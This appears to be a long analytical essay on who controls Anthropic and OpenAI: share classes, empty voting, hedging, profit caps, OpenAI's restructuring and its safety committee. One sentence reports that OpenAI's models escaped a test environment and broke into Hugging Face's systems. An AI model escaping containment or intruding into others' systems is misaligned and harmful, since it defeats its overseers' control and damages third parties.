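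A fund could still collect empty Class A votes with swaps or borrowed shares, but those votes would not decide anything. Fairly small blocks mattered at Henderson Investment and TELUS because a minority could veto each company's plan. At Anthropic, even all the votes of Class A, the class on sale, could not elect a director over the founders' objection. A large protest vote might embarrass the board, but a fund would have little need to hedge its shares to cast one.

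### If the founders cannot agree

The founders hold their majority as a group. The founders who remain in the Founder LLC decide by majority how it votes its share. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that if no majority forms, the Class F votes are generally cast in the same proportions as the Class A votes. This is proportional voting, which AMC's board used to raise its share cap. It greatly increases the influence of ordinary shareholders.

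Consider an investor who holds 10 percent of Class A. While the founders agree, the investor has 10 percent of 49.9 percent, or 4.99 percent of the general vote. In a deadlock, the Class F votes split in the same ratio as Class A, so the investor's choice also moves 10 percent of the other 50.1 percent, or 5.01 percent. The two add up to 10 percent. The same sum works for a holding of any size:

0.499*x* + 0.501*x* = *x*

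A holder's share of Class A therefore becomes their share of the whole vote, and a majority of Class A decides the result.

The table adds a case in which some Class A holders do not vote. It assumes that Class F votes are split in the same ratio as the votes cast, which is how Lichtenberg's description of the rule reads.

| Situation | Effective vote of a 10% Class A holder | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
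| Founders agree | 4.99% | The Founder LLC |
| Deadlock, and every Class A share votes | 10% | More than 50% of Class A |
| Deadlock, and 60% of Class A shares vote | 16.7% | More than 30% of Class A |

The investor's power grows by more than the change from 4.99 to 10 percent suggests. On the Shapley value, which measures how likely a voter is to tip a result, the Founder LLC normally has all the power and the investor has none. In a deadlock, a 10 percent holder among many tiny ones would have about 11 percent of it. The other holders are not all tiny, since the founders own at least 15 percent of Class A themselves, but in a deadlock they would presumably disagree about how to vote those shares too.

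A deadlock also changes how an investor's votes compare with their economic interest. Class A is at most two-thirds of Anthropic's stock, so an investor with 10 percent of the class owns at most 6.7 percent of the company. An unhedged investor who owns that maximum ordinarily has 4.99 percent of the vote, somewhat less than their economic interest. In a deadlock they have 10 percent of the vote, about one and a half times their economic interest. If they had hedged nine-tenths of the position, they would have the same 10 percent of the vote but less than 0.7 percent of the economic interest.

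Deadlocks should be rare while all seven founders remain. Seven people cannot tie on a yes-or-no question unless at least one abstains, as in a three-to-three split with one founder undecided. An election with several candidates could split them more easily, for example three, two and two. Once a founder leaves, the remaining six could divide evenly on any question.

A hedged investor would also find a deadlock hard to exploit. The investor has to hold the shares on the record date, and the founders' dispute might not begin until later, so only somebody who already had the shares or had heard about the dispute early could use them. On the rough count above, a 10 percent block could also require as many as 1.1 billion shares, about as many as Anthropic sold in the whole public offering, for which buyers paid almost $94 billion. Even with that block, the investor would need a lot of other support,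 and could win only the three seats and whatever resolutions were on the ballot.

The deadlock rule lets the company act when the founders are split, but it gives the decision to holders of shares that anybody can buy or borrow. If the Class F share went unvoted instead, Class A holders would still decide matters that need a majority of the votes cast. But they could never pass anything that needs a majority of all the votes in existence, as Delaware law normally requires for charter amendments and mergers, because they have only 49.9 percent of those votes.

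### When the founders leave

Class F disappears once the number of founders in the LLC has been below three for 90 days, so five of the seven have to leave before the countdown starts. After Class F disappears, Class A has the whole general vote, and the 10 percent holder in the example permanently has 10 percent of it.

Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed an early report that the founders' control would last as long as three of them kept a minimum number of shares. The structure that Anthropic filed instead counts the founders who remain in the LLC. Lichtenberg notes that a founder can keep a say in the controlling vote after giving away 98 percent of their shares. This matters because each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent. The sunset therefore depends mostly on founders leaving, and would not be triggered by a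 founder's financial stake becoming very small.

An outside investor cannot bring about the sunset by trading. If it happens, hedged votes become useful in ordinary elections for the first time. Anthropic planned for this with a staggered board. After Class F ends, the directors will divide into three groups of similar size and serve three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing. If the three seats that shareholders elect fall into different groups, only one will come up each year, so a fund that wanted all three would have to win three annual meetings in a row.

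That is far longer than Perry or Mason expected to wait for a profit, and a fund that keeps a hedge for years pays fees the whole time. A staggered board doesn't stop someone from borrowing shares before each meeting, but it makes the campaign slower and more visible. It also hinders unhedged shareholders with honest complaints, which is why most large American companies now elect every director annually.

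Winning all three seats would still leave the trust with its four. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The security of the trust's seats will therefore matter more after the sunset than it does now.

### The trust's four seats

The Class T share gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to elect and remove four directors, but no vote on other general matters. The trust has held four seats since February 2026, according to Zinner, who drew on the final prospectus. The trustees influence the company mainly by choosing directors, although they also give advice. They do not manage the company or set its strategy.

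A hedged investor cannot gain a seat on the trust by buying shares, because shareholders do not choose the trustees. The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed the prospectus. The existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating and governance committee. Trustees serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. The current four are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Anthropic describes them as financially disinterested, so they should have no stake in the company to hedge.

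The trust can fill four of the seven board seats, a majority of one, and Zinner notes that one of the four requires an additional approval. Without that approval, the trust would fill only three seats, the same number as the general vote. Vacancies have the same effect. In early October 2026, the trust had not yet replaced a director who resigned in May, which left the board with three directors chosen by the trust and three elected by shareholders. The charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie on the board if he was a director and had no conflict of interest.

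For now, the founders benefit from any vacancy in the trust's seats, because they control the other three board seats. A hedged investor would benefit only if the vacancy came while the founders were deadlocked or after Class F had ended. Even then, the investor would have to win all three shareholder seats to tie the board. This is possible but unlikely, and the trust can prevent it by filling its seats promptly.

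Anthropic has also considered what happens if Class T disappears or passes to someone else. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, even if the new holder had no commitment to it. This protection is useful but weaker than the trust, because whoever elected the majority of directors would choose the people who balance the public benefit against profit, and Delaware law gives directors wide latitude over that balance.

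### Who can overrule the trust?

An investor who cannot take over the trust's seats might instead try to abolish them. The charter gives the Class T share its powers, and the trust agreement sets the rules for the trustees who hold that share. A change to either document could weaken the trust, and the rules for amending them have changed over time.

When Anthropic designed its trust in 2023, it let ordinary stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agreed. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* calls these provisions "failsafe" and says the company expected the trustees to agree to most changes. The required supermajority rose as the trust gained more seats, because Anthropic reasoned that it would have more experience by then and the stakes would be higher.

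In principle, an attacker could have used borrowed or hedged shares to supply some of the votes this override required. In practice, a high threshold makes this harder. If a change requires, say, 80 percent of the votes, a fund can assemble the 20 percent needed to block it much more easily than the 80 percent needed to pass it. The more likely threat was that large investors with full economic interests might agree that the trust was costing them money and remove it to raise the value of their shares.

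Under the 2023 design, the company could also enforce the trust agreement in court, and so could groups of stockholders who had owned enough of the company for long enough, according to John Morley and colleagues' *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The holding period would exclude somebody who had borrowed shares for a few days, but it would not by itself exclude a long-standing shareholder who had hedged, since that person would still own the shares. The rule still requires more commitment than Delaware's test for suing over how a listed public benefit corporation balances interests. The Delaware statute sets no minimum holding period, and about 24,000 Anthropic shares would reach its $2 million threshold at the offering price.

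Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of the AI companies' safety commitments, argued in *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) that the override might leave the trust with little real authority. Anthropic had not published the thresholds or the trust agreement, so outsiders could not tell how many stockholders an override would take. The company also had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Stein-Perlman then obtained the charter from the State of Delaware and reported in *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* that it contained voting thresholds for changing the trust's powers. This reassured him only slightly, and his main concerns remained.

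The override was still drawing criticism shortly before the public offering. In June 2026, Fortune covered a paper that called Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but saw a weakness in this "kill switch", which let a supermajority of investors end the trust (Fortune, 2026).

By October the charter had changed. The LessWrong analysis by loops found no provision in it that let other shareholders override the trust. Class T could become ordinary stock only if the trust consented and supermajorities of several share classes agreed. The author inferred that any override had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not yet published. Later that month, Rijo reports, Anthropic filed agreements covering the trust and the founders along with its S-1, so the trust agreement is now public.

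Mowshowitz, writing after that filing, concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This is better evidence about the present structure than loops's account, which described a charter that Anthropic replaced for the offering. It also fits the design of the share classes. Class E lets employees vote only on a few protected matters, and the earlier press report had described it as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. If an override needs both groups, the founders could not remove the trust alone.

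Both readings can probably be right, each about its own document. Under section 242 of Delaware's corporation statute, a class of shares gets a separate vote on any charter amendment that would adversely change its powers. The trust holds the only Class T share, so it could normally veto such an amendment. An override would therefore have to work another way. Delaware lets a share's powers depend on outside events, so the charter might end the trust's powers after a specified vote. Alternatively, the trust agreement might let others change the trustees' instructions.

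Neither Mowshowitz's summary nor the cover pages of the S-1 say what majority of employees an override would require, and a simple majority would be far easier to assemble than three-quarters. It is also unclear whether Class A holders have a part in an override, and who would take the founders' place after Class F ends. Mowshowitz was reading the October version of the filing, which Anthropic revised several times before the sale, most recently in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

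If the founders and employees alone can overrule the trust, the public offering has closed the route that looked most promising for a hedged investor. Under the 2023 design, shares that investors could own and hedge counted towards removing the trust. Under the new one, the founders and employees would hold the votes that count, and an investor could try to persuade them but could not buy their special shares. If Class A holders also had to approve, an investor could use borrowed shares to help pass or block an override, but could not start one without the founders.

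### Class votes that Delaware law requires

Delaware's separate class vote also protects Class A and Class N, and it is the clearest case in which Class F's majority does not help the founders. A majority of Class A would have to separately approve any charter amendment that harmed that class's particular rights, such as one that cut its 49.9 percent share of the vote. In that vote, the founders could use their Class A shares but not their Class F share.

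The amendment needs the support of more than 50 percent of all Class A shares, so shares that nobody votes count against it. If holders of 70 percent of the class vote, opponents can defeat the amendment with 20 percent. A fund with a hedged 10 percent block would hold half the votes needed to do so. As at M-Flex, leaving out the controlling holder makes the vote easier to capture.

A fund that blocked such an amendment might profit as Mason hoped to at TELUS, by betting beforehand that the amendment would fail. But the fund could use the class vote only to block changes, not to elect a director or take a seat from the trust. The most plausible harm to safety would come if Anthropic wanted to strengthen the trust at Class A's expense and a hedged holder blocked the change.

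These votes should also be uncommon. In 2024, in litigation over Fox and Snap, the Delaware Supreme Court held that the class-vote rule covers only powers and rights peculiar to a class, not every right that comes with owning stock. Many charter amendments that shareholders dislike would therefore go only to the general vote, which Class F wins.

Class N shares normally have no vote, but they would get their own vote in the same circumstances. Amazon and Google together own 28 percent of Anthropic's stock, all of it Class N, so they very probably hold a majority of the class, which an outside fund could not outvote. If a fund bought their shares, those shares would usually stop being Class N.

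### When Class N shares become Class A

Class N shares generally convert into Class A when their owner sells or transfers them to an unaffiliated buyer, which gives the buyer votes that the seller did not have. The conversion does not reduce the founders' share of the general vote, because Class A still has 49.9 percent in total, spread over more shares.

Suppose, for example, that Class A is two-thirds of the company's stock and Amazon sells its whole 14.6 percent stake to one unaffiliated buyer. Class A would grow from 66.7 to 81.3 percent of the stock, and the buyer would own 18 percent of the class. The buyer would have about 9 percent of the general vote while the founders agree and 18 percent in a deadlock. A holder with 10 percent of Class A before the sale would have 8.2 percent after it. A sale to thousands of small investors would dilute existing holders just as much but create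 no new large block.

The buyer could hedge the new shares like any other Class A stock. Conversions will therefore gradually add to the supply of Anthropic votes that people can buy, borrow and hedge, and Class A cannot convert back. Class N is a little like hidden (morphable) ownership, since it is an economic interest that can turn into votes. But Anthropic has disclosed it, and the votes go to the next owner, so Amazon cannot suddenly vote 14.6 percent of the company's shares at a meeting.

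Because a share borrower takes full title, lending Class N shares to an unaffiliated fund might count as a transfer and turn them into voting stock. The fund would then have the votes while Amazon or Google kept the economic risk. If the fund later returned Class A shares, the lender would gain votes that its original shares did not carry. The conversion rule has exceptions, and the partners' contracts may forbid such loans, but a charter that relies on non-voting shares should make clear that lending them does not create votes.

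## What did OpenAI's profit caps do to investors' interests, and who holds control now?

OpenAI's controlling votes are even harder to buy than Anthropic's, because they belong to the board of a nonprofit that has no shareholders. From 2019 to 2025, OpenAI capped what its investors could earn, which changed their economic interest much as an options trade would have. It abolished the caps in October 2025 and gave the nonprofit a large block of ordinary equity. The nonprofit doesn't need that equity to appoint directors, so it could apparently sell or hedge its whole stake and still control the company.

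### The capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware charity. Its *Certificate of Incorporation* (2015) makes it a non-stock corporation, so nobody owns shares in the charity. Its directors choose their own successors, and *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) calls this kind of board self-perpetuating.

In 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. Early investors included the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and technology investor Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation. Microsoft put in $1 billion that July and far more later. The investors bought a share of future profits, while the nonprofit's board kept control of the subsidiary.

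OpenAI capped each investor's total return at a multiple of their investment. The cap was 100 times the investment for the first round, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps later. Profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI did not publish the full set of caps, as critics noted in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

According to Weiss in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, one apparent purpose of the profit caps was to make investors less likely to put money ahead of the public interest. OpenAI applied the same idea to its directors. Only a minority of them could have a financial stake in the subsidiary, and only those without one could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI had therefore deliberately separated votes from economic interest four years before Anthropic announced its trust.

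### Why a cap is a call option

An investor who accepts a cap has in effect sold a call option. Suppose the investor is entitled to a share *s* of the company's value *V*, up to a maximum payment of *K*. The investor receives:

min(*sV*, *K*) = *sV* − max(*sV* − *K*, 0)

The first term on the right is an ordinary share, and the second is a call option on that share with an exercise price of *K*. The nonprofit holds the option because it receives everything above *K*. The two parties' payments always add up to *sV*.

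For example, suppose $10 million buys 1 percent of a company worth $1 billion, with returns capped at 100 times the investment. The investor can receive at most $1 billion, which is what the stake is worth when the company reaches $100 billion. The table leaves out dilution from later share sales. It also assumes that the company pays out its whole value at once, whereas OpenAI would have paid out profits over many years.

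| Company's value | Value of 1 percent | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives from this stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $200 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $500 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |

Each extra $1 billion of company value earns the investor $10 million until the company is worth $100 billion. After that, the $10 million goes to the nonprofit instead. The change is more gradual before any payout, because a company worth $90 billion today might be worth much more or less by the time it pays. The investor's net economic interest, as Hu and Black measure it, therefore shrinks towards zero as the company's value rises past $100 billion.

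The profit caps changed what OpenAI's investors wanted from the people in control, and what those people's own organisation stood to gain. Unlike a shareholder with a collar, the investors had no votes, so the caps did not make them empty voters.

If a company can choose between being worth $100 billion for certain and a gamble with equal chances of ending up worth $20 billion or $180 billion, its expected value is the same either way. But the gamble cuts the investor's expected payment from $1 billion to $600 million and raises the nonprofit's from nothing to $400 million. The nonprofit would gain even from a gamble that lowered the company's expected value. With equal chances of ending up worth nothing or $160 billion, the company's expected value falls to $80 billion, but the nonprofit's expected payment rises to $300 million.

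This incentive would determine the nonprofit's behaviour only if money were its sole concern. Its directors had a legal duty to its mission, which might have led them to refuse such a gamble. The nonprofit also reportedly owned about 2 percent of the subsidiary in 2023, which gave them other financial interests to consider. Still, this is an awkward incentive for an organisation responsible for safety.

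Weiss raises a different problem, that caps make investors more averse to financial risk. Strict safety standards may require giving up money now for a larger payoff later, and an investor with little to gain from growth has less reason to do that. This is plausible for investors close to their caps, but those far below their caps would have behaved much like ordinary shareholders.

How far investors were below their caps depended on when they had invested. An investor who bought in at OpenAI's October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, with a hypothetical cap of ten times the investment, would not have reached the cap until the company was worth about $1.57 trillion. In November 2026 its valuation was reportedly still lower, at $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). The caps would therefore have restrained the earliest investors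 most, although later ones supplied most of the money.

### Could an investor undo the cap?

In principle, an investor could cancel the cap by buying a call on the same share with the same exercise price, which would pay max(*sV* − *K*, 0), the amount the cap takes away. But a dealer selling that call would want to hold OpenAI stock as a hedge, and the stock did not trade publicly, so the call would have been expensive if anyone had offered it at all.

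Investors had easier ways to get some of the upside back. They could put more money into a later round, which had its own cap, or buy shares in companies that would benefit from OpenAI's growth. Weiss points out that investors can also profit through commercial dealings with a startup, which a cap on equity returns does not limit. Microsoft had such interests from the start, as both a supplier and a rival of OpenAI.

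Investors could also have tried to hedge the part below the cap with put options or a swap. A dealer would have had trouble offsetting the risk of these trades too, because there was no market for borrowing OpenAI shares and selling them short.

No OpenAI investor is publicly known to have made either kind of trade, but this is weak evidence that none did, since such private contracts rarely become public. Neither trade would have given anyone votes. An investor who had bought back the upside would have had a stronger motive to press for growth, but could have done so only by informal means, such as refusing to provide more money.

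### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board used its control to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, against the wishes of nearly everyone with money in the company. It stated that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) gives a day-by-day account. The board had six members: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Brockman, who was not at the meeting, lost his position as chairman and resigned from the company the same day.

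The directors' reason for acting is disputed. Fried and Reiter think they acted at least partly because they believed the safety mission required it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recounts that an independent review later blamed a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. The episode is therefore a poor test of whether such a board would act on a safety concern, but a better one of whether directors can keep an unpopular decision in place when their power does not come from investors.

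The board's dismissal of Altman did not last. On 18 November, sources reported that the board wanted him back because of pressure from investors and employees. Two days later, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research lab. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Altman was chief executive again by 22 November, but he did not regain his board seat until later. Of the directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the new board, where Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him.

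The directors removed Altman as chief executive on 17 November and chose who replaced him over the next few days. His return also legally required the board's agreement, because investors could not outvote the directors.

The directors' control was only useful if employees stayed. A board can choose who runs an AI developer, but it cannot make researchers stay. If almost all the employees had left, the directors would have controlled a company with valuable models and hardly anyone to work on them. Microsoft made the threat to leave credible. According to the letter, it had promised a job to everyone at OpenAI who wanted one, so the employees could leave together without giving up their salaries or their research.

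The employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Fried and Reiter cite a *Harvard Law Review* note that calls employees with equity "superstakeholders", who will care more about profit than about a social mission. The pending sale is consistent with that claim, but in the letter the employees complained about the board's competence and the harm to OpenAI's mission. Loyalty to Altman, anger at the board and fear of losing money were all reasons to sign, so nobody can tell how many people would have signed without the sale.

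Microsoft's job offer made the employees' threat to leave less risky for them and harder for the directors to doubt, though the employees might have forced the board to give way without it. Neither Microsoft nor the employees needed any votes. Hedging would not have helped anyone in the dispute, because none of the votes were for sale.

Fried and Reiter treat the affair as a warning about self-appointed "mission guardians" in general. The more immediate result was a new OpenAI board, which later agreed to change the company's structure.

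### What the 2025 restructuring changed

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would have become a separate charity working in areas such as health and education. Opponents, including three Nobel laureates, asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, to stop the plan. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that giving up control would violate the nonprofit's duty to the public.

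OpenAI changed its recapitalization plan in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control. The Delaware attorney general reviewed the recapitalization for over a year with help from an independent financial adviser, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In October 2025 the Delaware and California attorneys general agreed not to object, in exchange for a long list of commitments.

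The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation and the business is OpenAI Group. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the ownership when the restructuring closed:

| Holder | Share of OpenAI Group's equity |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26%, worth about $130 billion |
| Microsoft | Roughly 27% |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% |

All of them own ordinary stock without a cap, so the Foundation no longer receives the profits above the old limits. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, puts the Foundation's loss at more than $250 billion and perhaps more than $500 billion in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. Not For Private Gain also thinks the public probably lost out, but gives no figure because OpenAI had not disclosed the old caps or the full terms of what the Foundation received in return. Without those terms, any estimate depends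 heavily on guesses about OpenAI's future value.

The Foundation did get a warrant that resembles its old option. This contract will give it more shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the price is above that level when the warrant expires, the more shares the Foundation receives. The value of the 26 percent stake implies that the company was worth about $500 billion at the time, so a tenfold rise would bring it to about $5 trillion if the number of shares stays the same.

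The November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion is two and a half times the starting value. Some of the increase came from selling new shares, so the price of each share has risen by less and must still at least quadruple. At the end of 2025, the Foundation's equity was worth about $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares about $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If those rights are the warrant, it made up about 16 percent of the combined value.

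Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed and might bias the Foundation's decisions about releasing models. This concern is reasonable, because the warrant would pay nothing if the share price were certain to reach nine times its starting level, but might pay a great deal if the price had equal chances of reaching six times and twelve times, which has the same average. But the Foundation's ordinary shares are currently worth far more than the warrant, and they lose value whenever the price falls. The Foundation therefore has less reason to favour unlikely but very large gains than it did under the caps, and more reason to care about OpenAI's ordinary commercial success.

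### The Foundation's powers over the business

The Foundation's control comes from a special class of stock called Class N, which has nothing to do with Anthropic's non-voting Class N. The main public source for its terms is the memorandum of understanding that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025). As long as the Foundation holds Class N stock, its board alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, and it can remove them too. OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

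- change its mission or its corporate governance guidelines
- merge, or sell its material assets
- issue more Class N stock, or create other stock that can vote on the election of directors
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder

Directors of OpenAI Group may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. This is stricter than the usual balancing rule for public benefit corporations. A majority of the directors must be independent of management.

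The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can demand changes to a model or stop its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but only observes meetings of the business's board. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports Kolter's May 2026 testimony that the committee had formally asked for delays to models twice and had caused other delays by requesting more information. It also reports his statement that nobody at the company had pushed back.

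The committee's record is otherwise hard to judge. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Not For Private Gain could not find out whether the committee had known of earlier warning signs, and found no evidence that it had its own staff. Stokel-Walker reports that under OpenAI's safety framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on whether a model is safe to release. The committee therefore has to know enough to intervene.

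The committee's power to approve safety decisions also has weaker legal protection than the power to appoint directors. It rests on an unpublished contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group. The two organisations could presumably change the contract without asking other shareholders, although they have to tell California's attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority.

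Mostly the same people would be on both sides of that agreement. When the restructuring closed, all the Foundation's directors except Kolter also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. Two new directors joined both boards in July 2026. In September the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined only the Foundation's board, apparently meeting a requirement that a second Foundation director not sit on the Group's board. If nobody else has left, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the business they are supposed to oversee.

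### Would the Foundation keep control without its equity?

The California memorandum ties control to holding Class N stock, but sets no minimum for the Foundation's holding of that stock or for its economic interest. The Foundation could therefore apparently sell its ordinary equity and still appoint every director, with the warrant as its only remaining financial interest in the company. A sale of equity is also not among the events that require notice to California's attorney general, unless it amounts to a change of control.

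The Foundation has good reasons to sell some shares. It has promised $25 billion for health research and for protecting society against risks from AI, and most of its wealth is in one company. Selling would also reduce the conflict between its safety duties and its investments. By September 2026 its stake was worth close to $200 billion, so a safety decision that cut OpenAI's share price by 10 percent would have cost it almost $20 billion.

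The Foundation would keep more control by hedging its shares than by selling them. OpenAI correctly states that the Foundation can replace directors at any time, but Not For Private Gain found in the company's charter that shareholders can also remove them by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and only the Foundation can appoint replacements. The Foundation would lose votes in a removal contest if it sold its ordinary shares, but not if it hedged them with a swap or a collar.

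The next table shows how much difference this makes, assuming that each share has one vote, that the rule counts all shares, including unvoted ones, and that the Foundation opposes the removal.

| Foundation's position | Its share of the removal vote | Support needed among all other shares |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its 26%, unhedged | 26% | 90% |
| Keeps its 26%, fully hedged | 26% | 90% |
| Falls to 15% through sales or dilution | 15% | 78% |
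| Sells everything | 0% | 67% |

With 26 percent, the Foundation needs only about another 7.4 percent of the votes to protect a director. On the ownership figures from October 2025, nobody could remove a director over the Foundation's objection without Microsoft's support, because the remaining shareholders had only 47 percent. These protections have probably weakened a little as OpenAI has sold new shares. The approval rules also let OpenAI Group issue another class of shares, Class B, in acquisitions without the Foundation's consent. The wording suggests that Class B shares may have some vote on directors, in which case issuing more of them could dilute the Foundation further.

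If the Foundation fully hedged its stake, it would be an empty voter in a vote to remove directors, and it would still control the board through Class N. Whether that would be a problem depends on what one thinks should motivate a safety body. Hedging would remove most of the financial conflict that selling would remove, and it would leave the Foundation's appointments more secure than selling would.

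### Which votes could end the Foundation's control?

The vote most likely to end the Foundation's control is one by its own board. The California memorandum lets that board decide whether to give up the Class N stock. If a simple majority is enough, six of its eleven directors could give it up. No investor can buy those votes, because the Foundation has no shares. More realistic concerns are pressure on the directors and their own outside interests. According to Not For Private Gain, both directors who joined in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

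Shareholders cannot take away the Foundation's Class N rights by themselves. They could vote for a merger, a new class of voting stock or a charter amendment, but each would need the Foundation's written approval if it threatened those rights. Removing directors would not help much either, since the Foundation would choose their successors, but it could let shareholders put pressure on directors who gave the mission more weight than shareholders wanted.

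The attorneys general of California and Delaware provide a further check. The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the mission or a reduction in its Class N rights, and Delaware must receive advance notice of significant governance changes. These notice requirements don't include a veto, so an attorney general who objected would have to persuade OpenAI to back down or go to court, probably arguing that the Foundation's directors had breached their duties to the charity.

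As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain knew of no amendments to OpenAI Group's charter, and the Foundation still held its Class N stock. A public offering would be the most obvious occasion for a change. OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for one in June 2026 but had not decided on timing (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In September, Altman ruled out an offering that year, partly because of work still to do on safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*), and the likely date is now 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*).

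Listing the shares would make them much easier to borrow and hedge, so outsiders could gather empty votes for a contest over removing directors. At current thresholds, those votes would rarely be enough to defeat the Foundation. A greater danger is that OpenAI might struggle to sell shares at a good price while the Foundation has this much power. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried said that OpenAI might then ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. California's memorandum can end only if both OpenAI and the state agree in writing, so the decision would rest partly with an elected official.

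## Is a safety trust with votes and no financial stake a case of empty voting?

A safety trust with votes and no financial stake is an empty voter by definition. *Empty Voting and Hidden Morphable Ownership* (Hu and Black, 2006) describes empty voters as having "limited, zero, or even negative economic ownership". The Long-Term Benefit Trust fits this description because it elects most of Anthropic's board through a share that pays nothing. The OpenAI Foundation is a partial case, because it appoints every director of OpenAI's business but held only about a quarter of the equity after the 2025 restructuring.

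Hu and Black set aside votes that a charter openly separates from economic interest, a separation investors can take into account when they buy. But investors and others who know about the trust in advance still don't know whether its trustees will vote well. A trustee has the same weakness as a hedge fund that has fully hedged its shares, because neither loses money on a bad decision, though the fund may also have a reason to want one.

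### Why votes usually follow the residual claim

The legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel made the classic argument that shareholders have the best incentive to vote well. They held that votes should go with the "residual claim", the right to whatever remains after the company has paid everyone else. Their reasoning also explains why control tends to pass to lenders when a company can't pay its debts, since any extra dollar then goes to the lenders.

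By this reasoning, a trustee is a poor choice of voter. If the trust's directors turn down a $10 billion opportunity for no good reason, the trustees lose no money. Even a small benefit, such as a job offer or a donation to a favourite cause, might also sway them because, unlike a fund that has hedged most of its stake, they have no financial loss to weigh against it.

But companies already rely on many voters who don't bear the results of their votes. Fisch (2021), in *Mutual Fund Stewardship and the Empty Voting Problem*, applies the term to mutual funds, whose managers vote shares for the savers who own the fund. Hamermesh and Hu (2024) think that misaligned voting by institutional investors is increasingly common and no longer just a hedge fund strategy. They regard this as a problem, but it also means that a rule against every voter without a personal stake would disqualify much of the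 ordinary shareholder vote.

### What the models of vote trading show

*Empty voting and the efficiency of corporate governance* (Brav and Mathews, 2011) models a trader who can hold votes and economic interest separately. The trader is a hedge fund or similar investor with better information than the other shareholders, and the company faces a decision that will raise or lower its value. The trader acquires votes by the record date and can trade again before the meeting, while other people's buying and selling hides its orders. It votes for the better decision if it still owns shares on balance, and for the worse one if it has sold so many that it is net short.

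Brav and Mathews found that such a trader can improve decisions overall, even though it sometimes votes to destroy value. As a rough illustration, suppose the trader always determines the result and is net short in one vote out of four. The company then makes the right decision 75 percent of the time. That is an improvement if the other shareholders would have been right 60 percent of the time, but not if they would have been right 90 percent.

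Brav and Mathews also found that the trader is more likely to help when separating votes from shares is expensive on the record date, and more likely to do harm when it is cheap and the other shareholders usually vote well. A plausible reason is that a trader who can't get votes cheaply has to buy more shares, which give it a stake in a good result.

To profit from voting to destroy value, a trader needs to buy a contract that pays out when the company does badly, and nobody would knowingly sell that contract cheaply to a person who can cause the damage. *Derivatives Trading and Negative Voting* (Spamann, 2012) shows that the trade can still be profitable if the sellers can't see who is buying.

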